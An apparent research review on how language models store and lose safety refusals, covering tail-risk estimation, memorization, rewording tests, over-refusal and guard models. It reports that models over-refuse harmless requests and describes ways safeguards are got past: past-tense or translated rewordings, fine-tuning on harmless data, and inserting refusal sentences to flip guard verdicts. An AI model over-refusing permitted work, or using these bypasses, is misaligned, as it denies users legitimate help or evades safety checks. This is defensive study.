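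Sampling ordinary requests doesn't help much with rare harms. A kind of request that makes up 1 in 20,000 would appear on average 0.015 times in a sample of 300. Writing 300 rewordings of one request doesn't give 300 independent tests of a harm either, because they all ask for the same thing.

Rare failures are different from rare harms, because a model can have thousands of training examples about a harm and still fail on it once in 10,000 answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for such failures by repeatedly asking five models the same 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, 74.0% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

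Some of these failures may be errors by the automatic judge that scored the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of the questions would appear to produce harm. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge is usually more accurate than that, but the larger figures are probably somewhat inflated.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Because direct testing is expensive, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts failures that are too rare to appear in a test. It uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to that query shows the harmful behaviour. Even when no answer in the test is harmful, some queries are more likely than others to produce a harmful one. The method extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities in the test to estimate the highest probability in a larger set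 of queries.

The extrapolation relies on a power law. If *Q(n)* is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, then −log *Q(n)* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The base-10 value of −log *Q(n)* has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the worst of 10,000 and about 10⁻³·⁴ for the worst of 100,000.

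Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

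Other methods make the failure more common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so an answer that is 1,000 times as likely after the alteration counts as one thousandth of an answer. With this technique, called importance sampling, they estimated failure rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

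Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead, which requires no initial examples of the failure. They estimated events as rare as one in a billion. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples after training were enough to keep 95% of estimates within about 1.2 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of roughly 16. However, they used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and events whose true probability they could check, such as whether certain tokens appear. They have not shown the same accuracy for harmful behaviour in a large model.

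All three methods need someone to name the harm first. Jones and colleagues had separate queries for each substance, and they assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, with attackers who don't adapt. Angell and colleagues also forecast risk on new queries, but they randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, so for nearly every query they treated as new, the test set contained another rewording of the same question. These experiments show that developers can forecast rare failures on known harms. But the experiments did not vary the safety data, so they can't show whether models fail more often on harms with few training examples.

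### Private training, deduplication and compression

If a model depends on memorizing rare examples, methods that limit memorization should hurt performance on rare cases first. Differentially private training has this effect almost by design, because it usually lets one example change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^*ε*, where *ε* is a number the developer chooses. The limit is looser for several examples of the same kind.

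Suppose a model trained on no examples about forged notes declines 10% of requests for them, and *ε* is 1. Under the strictest form of the guarantee, one example can raise this rate to at most 27%, two to at most 73%, and three to at most 90%. Private training therefore prevents the model from learning much from a single example, but leaves what it learns from many examples almost intact. Feldman reports that other researchers have found that private training and compression both reduce accuracy more for less common groups, especially on atypical examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* adds that privacy methods meant to suppress noise also discard valid rare cases. This evidence concerns accuracy, so the effect on refusals remains a prediction.

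Deduplication, which removes repeated texts from the training data, could cause a similar problem. Deleting exact copies loses no information, but a filter that also removes near-copies might reduce five versions of a rare harmful request to one. Whether this matters depends on how much the model would have learned from the differences between the versions, and the long-tail theorem doesn't establish that.

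Compressing a trained model, by removing some of its weights (pruning) or storing them with less precision (quantization), makes it smaller or reduces the compute it needs. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that compressed image classifiers kept almost the same overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a small subset of images. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, compared four pruning methods on medical images. In their chest X-ray data, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. Accuracy generally fell earlier and further for rarer conditions, although the strength of this pattern depended on the pruning method.

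Language models don't show the same pattern consistently. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression damaged performance in languages with less training data. But in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three language models lost a larger share of their accuracy on well-known facts than on obscure ones. When they removed a fixed number of weights from each small group, the models kept a share of their accuracy on obscure facts that was 23 to 40 percentage points higher than the share they kept overall. A second set of questions gave less consistent results. Before compression, the models answered far fewer obscure questions correctly than well-known ones, and some of those correct answers may have been guesses rather than memorized facts. Even so, the result counts against a general rule that compression erases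 rare knowledge first.

Compressing a model can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and numerical format, using models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while text quality stayed about the same or improved. The effect depended heavily on the format, and one moderate form of quantization changed refusal rates by less than 3 points in every model. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that refusals by a model that also takes images fell sharply as pruning increased from 30% to 50% of its weights.

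These are average refusal rates, so they don't show whether refusals for rare harms disappear first. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes studies of social bias in which quantization was 3 to 11 times as likely to change a model's uncertain answers as its confident ones. This is an indirect reason to expect refusals for rare harms to disappear first, if the model is less certain about harms it has rarely seen. A direct test would compare refusals for rare and common harms before and after compression, with enough prompts for each. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 85% on a single harm requires about 140 independent prompts for each version of the model.

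## What does a model store when it is trained to refuse?

To decline a harmful request, a model has to treat the request as harmful and then write a refusal. It could memorize one of these steps and generalize the other. A model might recite the same refusal every time but recognize harms that its safety data never covered. Or it might write a thoughtful refusal to a request for forged notes but help with every other kind of forgery. Refusal rates alone don't distinguish these cases.

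### Learning a fixed refusal

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of answers to harmless prompts and over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama's answers to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information". Zhang and colleagues argue that such refusals are outliers, meaning text that the original model would have been unlikely to write and that hardly varies with the request. If so, a model should learn and lose these refusals easily.

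To test how easily a model learns to refuse, the researchers trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The target answer to the harmful prompts was either one fixed refusal, one fluent sentence unrelated to the request, or a natural answer written for that prompt, which explained the harm and redirected the user. With either fixed sentence, the model's answers matched the target almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, both on the training prompts and on harmful prompts kept out of training. The model therefore learned the fixed refusal in much the same way as the irrelevant sentence. The match was much lower for natural answers, but this is weak evidence that the model learned them less well, because a good answer can be worded in many ways.

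The researchers also measured the gradient for each kind of answer, which is the change that training on the answer would make to the model's weights. They used the same four harmful prompts for each kind and looked only at the output layer.

| Desired answer | Loss | Size of gradient | Similarity to fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
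| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural answer to the prompt | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The loss measures how unlikely the answer was under the model beforehand. If it is the usual average per token, a loss of 6.74 means a typical token of the fixed refusal had a probability of about 1 in 850, compared with about 1 in 3 for the natural answers. The fixed refusal therefore required a change about eight times as large. In the last column, 1 means two gradients point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated.

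These figures fit the outlier account, but they come from only four prompts. The natural answers came from a chat model built on the same base model, so the base model was likely to assign them high probability anyway. They also differ from the fixed refusal in length and content, and the measurements can't separate the effects of these factors.

### What further training removes

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts each. They compared stock refusals drawn at random from a list, ordinary answers from each model's chat version, and natural answers, which the chat version wrote when told to analyse why a prompt was harmful and respond accordingly. For Qwen and Llama, they first had to weaken the chat version's tendency to refuse. This cut the share of Llama's natural answers that opened with a conventional refusal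 from 94% to 0.2%.

They then trained each model on another 10,000 prompts, all harmless. The table shows the share of harmful answers to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, before and after this further training.

| Model | Stock refusals | Chat version's answers | Natural answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
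| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on natural answers gave the fewest harmful answers at both points, but they also lost much of their safety, and all three ended up giving harmful answers to more than half the prompts. The evidence that natural answers make safety last longer is weaker than the evidence that they make models safer to begin with. Llama's harmful rate rose by 26 percentage points with natural answers and 38 with stock refusals. Mistral's rose by nearly the same amount with each, 60 and 63 points, and Qwen's rose more with natural answers, by 30 points compared with 26.

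Natural answers had a clearer advantage in a separate test on Llama. After further training on 7,473 school mathematics problems, the model's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 67.7% to 34.2% when it had been trained on natural answers, and from 60.6% to 16.2% when it had been trained on a fixed refusal. Preference training didn't prevent the loss of refusals either. One Mistral chat model gave almost no harmful answers after preference training on standard safety data, but gave them to 75% of the prompts after further training on harmless data. The figure was 71% when the preferred answers had been chosen for naturalness.

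Zhang and colleagues suggest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, as an easy way to predict which safety training will last. They measured the original model's perplexity on the trained model's answers to harmful prompts. Within each pairing of model and dataset, higher perplexity went with a larger loss of safety, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67. When they pooled all the settings, the correlation fell to 0.28, so perplexity accounted for only about 8% of the variation in safety loss.

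A better-controlled comparison used one pool of safe answers and varied only which ones were preferred in training. After further training, the harmful rate was 58.6% when the preferred answers were the least surprising ones, compared with 65.8% when they were the most surprising. Unsurprising answers therefore seem to last a little longer, but the 7-point difference is small compared with the loss of more than 40 points in both cases.

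### A memorized answer with a general trigger

In the learning experiment, the model also gave the irrelevant sentence, which has nothing to do with harm, in response to harmful prompts it had not trained on. It had memorized the wording and learned a more general rule about when to use it. Refusing in the same words each time is therefore poor evidence that a model has memorized which requests to refuse.

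However, the new prompts in that experiment came from the same collection as the training prompts, and the rule had limits outside it. On AdvBench, which comes from a different source, the Llama model trained on fixed refusals declined only 61% of the prompts, and the one trained on natural answers declined 68%. The two models had almost identical results on XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them. The fixed-refusal model declined 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 75.5% and 9.6% for the natural-answer model. The style of the training answers therefore had little effect on when the model declined. The rule may still depend on surface cues in the request, and only tests with reworded requests can show whether it does.

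Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones before they start to answer. They trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. It was about 99.7% accurate for the fixed-refusal model, the natural-answer model and the base model, which had no safety training. All the harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so the classifier may have picked up differences in style or topic. If it did detect harmfulness, the result suggests that models learn the distinction in pretraining and that safety training teaches them how to respond to it.

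Stronger evidence comes from *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that had stopped refusing. Training on 100 harmless examples raised the rate of harmful answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The researchers converted the activations at each layer into predicted words. In the damaged model, the signal for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for words that begin a helpful answer grew earlier and became stronger. They also copied activations between the intact and damaged models and found that the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused or complied.

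Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still represents the harm but no longer turns it into a refusal. They also cite two results in support: a few safety examples restore the refusals, and starting the answer with refusal-like words can halve the rate of harmful answers without any training. The second result is weak evidence, because a model that has already begun to apologize will probably decline any request. The layer-by-layer results are more convincing, though they track refusal words rather than the concept of harm.

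Both studies concern safety training with many examples, and neither varies the number of examples per harm, so they can't show whether a model recognizes a harm that appeared only once in that training. They do suggest that if a model already recognizes a harm from pretraining, a rare example may only have to connect that harm to the refusal the model has already learned from common harms. If the model doesn't recognize the harm, the harm won't trigger the refusal, even if the model has learned it well.

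### How much post-training data a model reproduces

Researchers can also find out what a model has stored by getting it to reproduce its training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, did this with OLMo 2 13B, whose developers published the 939,000 examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Special symbols mark the start of a user's message to a chat model, and these symbols usually appear only in post-training. When the researchers gave the model only these symbols, it wrote a user's question and often an answer. They repeated this a million times and looked for the training example closest to each output.

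How much the model appears to reproduce depends on the measure of similarity. Barbero and colleagues first counted the character changes needed to turn one text into another. With a threshold of 90% similarity, almost nothing counted as memorized. They then used an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With a threshold of 0.95 out of 1, they found at least ten times as much memorization. One arithmetic question differed from its training example only in the wrong multiple-choice options. It scored 0.986 by meaning but only 0.699 by characters.

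Barbero and colleagues also trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 of these generated examples. On most tests it did about as well as a model trained on the real data, though it was clearly worse at following precise instructions. The generated texts therefore contain much of what is useful in the originals. But they need not be copies, because a model that had learned what arithmetic questions look like could closely match examples it had never trained on. The researchers did not compare their results with a model trained without the original examples, so their figures don't separate memorization from generalization.

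The results provide little evidence about safety examples. Barbero and colleagues include safety data in what they call alignment data but give no separate figure for it, and the close matches they show are mostly mathematics and reasoning questions. One training prompt that looks like safety data is a request for a story with all refusal language removed, but it appears only as the nearest match to an unrelated question about a film, with a score of 0.80.

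Rare safety examples may also be hard to extract, because the model was more likely to reproduce examples that resembled its earlier training data or appeared in many versions. A singleton has no other versions, although it may resemble something from pretraining. Even if the method recovered a safety prompt, that would show only that the model can write the request, not that it has learned how to answer it.

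### Which training methods leave copies

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the desired answer, so it can easily teach a model to copy that answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on people's choices between answers and use it to score the language model's own answers, so the language model never trains on the answers people chose. Direct preference learning skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs of answers.

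Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, compared these methods on machine-written Python programs. They counted an example as memorized if the model completed it almost word for word and a control model that had not trained on it did not. This form of counterfactual memorization takes less compute because it uses one control model for all the examples. After supervised fine-tuning, a small Gemini model had memorized 17.6% of the examples. The share was 0.9% when the same examples were used to train the reward model. For prompts used in reinforcement learning, it was under 0.5% even after 70 passes through the data. Two Gemma models trained with direct preference learning memorized 18.2% and 19.5%, but this comparison is less exact because the models are different.

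Reinforcement learning didn't erase everything the model had memorized in supervised fine-tuning. Of 319 memorized programs, between 43% and 47% remained memorized afterwards. Developers usually penalize a model for drifting far from its starting point during reinforcement learning, and this penalty helps preserve what it has memorized. Before reinforcement learning, the model reproduced invented private file paths in 54.8% of cases. This rate stayed the same with a strong penalty and fell to 12.6% with a weak one. A stock refusal learned in supervised fine-tuning may well survive reinforcement learning in the same way.

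In one failed run, reinforcement learning taught a language model a useless rule without making it memorize any examples. Between 40% and 50% of the lines in the programs were comments, which begin with "#" in Python, and the reward model had learned to score all lines from these programs highly. With a weak penalty, the language model ended up writing "#" in response to everything. A model trained with a reward that favours refusals too strongly could similarly learn to refuse harmless requests.

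Most of these results concern code. Pappu and colleagues found similarly little memorization of reward-model data in two natural-language datasets, including Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. But memorization here means copying text, and a reward model could teach a language model to refuse forged notes without the language model being able to repeat any example.

Newer evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Barbero and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The model also assigned many of the questions a higher probability after that training than before, in some cases rising from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Part of this rise may come from learning the general style of the questions. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a 2025 survey, reports that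 research on how memorization passes through reinforcement learning is limited.

In *WildTrace*, the largest comparison so far, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) put a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning, using more than 2.5 million examples in total. They held back some examples at each stage and tried to tell them apart from examples the model had trained on. The best method scored 0.529 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its average was 0.58 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.52 after preference training and 0.49 after reinforcement learning.

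At realistic scale, with far more data and few repetitions, a single example seems to leave very little trace that current methods can detect. Earlier experiments with small datasets and many repetitions probably exaggerate how much a commercial model memorizes. However, the examples covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general questions, not safety. Averaging over mostly ordinary examples could also hide a few unusual ones that the model memorized, and the long-tail theory predicts that most memorization involves such unusual examples.

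In the refusal experiments, supervised fine-tuning taught both a fixed sentence and a rule for using it on new prompts. This contradicts the popular view that supervised fine-tuning only memorizes and reinforcement learning always generalizes. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces that view to experiments on synthetic tasks, and points out that later studies differed in training length, data quality and base model strength.

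### Separating recall from prediction

Tiwari and colleagues proposed the prior-aware metric to tell memorized texts from merely common ones without retraining a model. It splits a training text into a beginning *p* and an ending *s*, and counts the text as memorized if

$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to write the ending after that beginning, and the second requires the ending to be much more likely there than after other beginnings. To estimate *P(s)*, the researchers gave the model 5,000 other beginnings from the training data and averaged the probability of the same ending. They set *n* separately for each model, using endings known to be easy to predict.

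Across 50 texts, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, so it ranks texts fairly well but can't replace the full comparison. The ratio also showed that, in a set of texts that each appeared only once in the training data, about 40% of those the usual test would label memorized had common endings. So a model can reproduce a text that appeared only once in its training data without having memorized it.

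Nobody appears to have applied the metric to refusals. Tiwari and colleagues tested only base models, and they warn that post-training changes the distribution from which one should sample the other beginnings. The choice of distribution can change the ratio substantially. Suppose a model gives the same refusal to every harmful prompt with probability 0.9 and never gives it to harmless ones, and *p* is the request for a forged dentist's note. If a tenth of the other prompts are harmful, *P(s)* is 0.09 and the ratio is 10, which makes the refusal look specific to the forged note. If all the other prompts are harmful, *P(s)* is 0.9 and the ratio is 1, which correctly shows that the model gives this refusal to harmful prompts in general.

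By contrast, a natural answer that mentions the dentist and the gym lesson is unlikely after any other prompt, so its ratio would be high even if the model could have written it without training on that example. For such answers, a researcher would still need to compare models trained with and without the example.

### Memorization and the curvature of the loss

Other researchers look for memorization in the weights. If a small change to the weights in some direction makes a model's predictions much worse, the loss is sharply curved in that direction. The loss for a single memorized text tends to curve sharply because the model needs precise weights to reproduce it. The directions involved differ from text to text, so they look almost flat when the loss is averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts share remain curved.

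In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used this difference to remove memorized text from OLMo 2 7B. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activations entering certain weight matrices and the gradients backpropagated to them. They used these to estimate the average curvature in each direction. In three late layers, they kept the most curved directions, which together held 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

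The edit reduced the share of a set of memorized passages that the model completed exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model's scores after the edit were 95% to 106% of the original on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on recalling facts and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. In one problem it reasoned correctly up to the last step, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

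The edit also damaged rare facts most. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. This would be expected if a model stores common knowledge in shared directions and rare knowledge in separate ones. But low curvature doesn't prove memorization, since low-curvature directions may also hold precise skills that few texts need. Merullo and colleagues also warn that the removed text may return after further training.

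They did not test refusals, but Guo and colleagues measured curvature for refusals to explain why they are fragile, not to separate memorized refusals from general ones. On 100 harmful prompts, the most curved directions held 49% of the measured curvature, compared with 27% for science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, the peak curvature in part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

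The first result can't show that safety training stored a shared mechanism for refusing different harms, because Guo and colleagues took the measurement before that training. Refusals also share much of their wording, which would concentrate the curvature even if the model recognized each harm separately. Because the measurement pools all 100 prompts, a refusal for a rare harm could depend on its own directions without visibly changing the result.

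## Does safety training hold when a request is reworded?

If a model declines a request but helps with a paraphrase or translation of it, its refusal depended at least partly on the wording. The tests in this section use public collections of well-known harms, which safety data probably covers with many examples. They therefore concern narrow data and can't show how a model would handle rewordings of a case that appears only once in its safety data.

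A model's behaviour may also change because the rewording altered the meaning of the request, or because the model's answers vary even when the prompt is the same. A careful test therefore checks that each rewording preserves the meaning, and repeats the original prompt to measure how much the answers vary.

### How much wording matters

In 2024, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* reported that putting harmful requests in the past tense was often enough to get past the refusals of leading models. In late 2025, Said and Sani tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* and found that tense still mattered. However, they used only 60 basic prompts. A question about the past also doesn't mean quite the same as a request for help now, so some of the difference may be due to meaning rather than tense.

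Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, ran a better-controlled test. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each request came in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. No form drew the most unsafe answers from every model. Of 20 comparisons between a new form and the original, six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the new form produced fewer unsafe answers.

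These averages hide changes on individual requests. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the originals, but 27.8% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of the five forms. Chance variation doesn't explain this, since the verdict never changed when Zhou and colleagues gave two of the models each original prompt five times. Leaving out rewordings that had lost the original meaning also made little difference to the results.

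Still, each model's failures tended to fall on the same requests across wordings. If failures in the five forms had been independent, between 26% and 58% of requests would have received at least one unsafe answer, but 12% to 28% did. A model's answer to one wording is therefore a fairly good predictor of its answer to another, which counts against the idea that it memorized particular wordings. The models were also inconsistent on harmless requests. Of 250 that merely look risky, they answered between 6% and 18% in the original wording but declined them in another.

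Other tests suggest a larger effect but are harder to interpret. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B. In the original wording, 11% of questions got at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% in the worst rewording. Choosing the worst of many rewordings gives rare failures more chances to appear, so wording may account for only part of the increase.

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B on about 10,000 harmless prompts, including 2,000 originals and their rewordings. Each model refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals passed a threshold for inconsistency with similar prompts it had accepted, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The inconsistency score relies partly on each model's internal representations, so it may not be comparable between models. Even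 so, a model that rarely refuses harmless prompts can still be inconsistent about which ones it refuses.

### Training on reworded examples

When a model fails to refuse harmful requests reworded in a known way, adding examples of that rewording to its training data can teach it to refuse them. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could learn to refuse harmful past-tense requests when its training data included examples of them. This result doesn't show whether training on some rewordings also makes a model robust to others.

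*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested whether rewording an answer changes the verdict of a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Of the answers that the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA Guard confidently classified as unsafe, half had at least one rewording that it classified as safe. The researchers then trained six guards to give all rewordings of an answer similar scores, which cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%.

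The benefit carried over unevenly to styles not used in that training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. All six guards changed their verdicts less often on answers they had confidently judged unsafe, but three changed them more often on answers they had confidently judged safe. In the larger Granite Guardian, the rate for confidently safe answers rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. For these three guards, training seems to have replaced some missed harm with false alarms. The comparison is rough because training changed the guards' scores, and therefore which answers fell into each group.

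Consistency training aims for more general robustness by teaching a model to respond to a prompt containing irrelevant or manipulative text as it would without that text. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, report that this made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to such text. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a version that used 100 harmful prompts for training and a different 100 for testing, all disguised in the same format. Success on that test would show that the training carries over to new requests, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of disguise.

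### How harmless phrases come to cause refusals

Most of the language in a harmful prompt is harmless. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains phrases such as "can you help me" and "create a video". Safety training makes the model more likely to refuse the whole prompt, so the model may come to associate refusal with any part of it. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless parts that the model associates with refusal.

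The researchers extracted the triggers by having GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally and securely. They kept a trigger only if GPT-4o answered it instead of refusing. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changed the words but kept every object, event and action. Level 2 could drop one of these, and level 3 could drop any number.

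The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 that had lost most of its refusals. One run used only harmful prompts paired with refusals, and another also included harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. The table shows how often the model declined the harmless triggers after each run.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and helpful answers |
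|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The mixed run is better evidence about triggers than the run with only refusals, because a model can fit refusal-only data by declining everything. In the mixed run, rewording alone made almost no difference to the refusal rate, which fell sharply only when the rewriting removed much of the content. Llama 2 showed the same pattern under a slightly different training method, with refusal rates of 66.9%, 66.1%, 62.3% and 31.7%. The models therefore seem to have associated refusing with the situations in the training prompts more than with exact phrases. Xue and colleagues also found that the harmless requests Llama 2 declined produced internal activations closer to those of the triggers than the requests it answered did, although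 this is only a correlation.

Over-refusal of this kind is evidence against pure memorization. A model that had memorized only its training prompts would respond to a new, harmless request about filing cabinets as it did before safety training. If it refuses instead, it has applied a rule from the theft example, but one based on a feature the two requests share, such as office documents, rather than on theft. This isn't generalization in the strict sense, because the behaviour is wrong. A rewording test with only harmful requests would not reveal the mistake, because a rule about office documents would also lead the model to refuse every rewording of the theft.

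The problem could be worse for harms that are rare in the training data. If the data contain one request to forge a dentist's note and no honest requests about dentists, declining every request about dentists fits the data as well as declining forgery does. Adding an honest request that closely resembles the forgery request would help rule out the overly broad rule.

Xue and colleagues propose a remedy based on the same logic. They paired 248 triggers with helpful answers and used these pairs as the harmless part of the training data, in place of about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. These are the results for the same Llama 3 model.

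| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests declined | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics problems declined | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries declined | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful declined | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not declined (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The triggers removed much of the over-refusal but made the models slightly less safe. Xue and colleagues write that refusals of harmless requests fell below the level before training, but this happened in only 2 of 20 comparisons across all their models and training methods. The Alpaca model is a weak standard for comparison, since it declined nearly every mathematics problem and had hardly learned to tell requests apart. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they may have misjudged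 some answers.

Another test supports the idea that harmless examples need to be close to the harmful ones. The model declined 21.1% of general requests when the researchers trained it on the original triggers, 54.6% when they used level 2 rewrites instead, and 60.3% with level 3 rewrites. None of these experiments varied the number of examples per harm.

The form of the refusals in the training data may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models wrongly declined fewer harmless requests when their training answers gave reasons without a refusal phrase. The earlier comparison between fixed refusals and natural answers found almost no such difference, so the effect may depend on how researchers write the answers.

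A model can be safe without often refusing harmless requests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Separate safeguards can still cause over-refusal. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5, which runs behind classifiers, refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic says the classifiers for the model's successor, Fable 5.1, still block some harmless uses as a precaution.

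### Guard models that mistake refusal language for safety

Guard models can learn a similar false association from the answers in their training data. Developers often have safety-trained models write the harmless answers and models without safety training write the harmful ones, so refusal language appears almost only in answers labelled harmless.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted the labels in two such datasets. WildGuardMix has 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "harmless". GR-Train has 43,074 answers, including 19,750 refusals, of which only 114 are labeled "harmful". Answers that claim to refuse and then give harmful help are therefore absent from the first dataset and rare in the second.

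The researchers inserted a refusal sentence into 282 harmful answers without changing anything else. They tried three refusal sentences and counted how often at least one of them changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that contained no refusal, such as a fact about Paris. The table shows the results when the sentence was at the start of the answer.

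| Guard model | Training data | Verdict changed by a refusal | Verdict changed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

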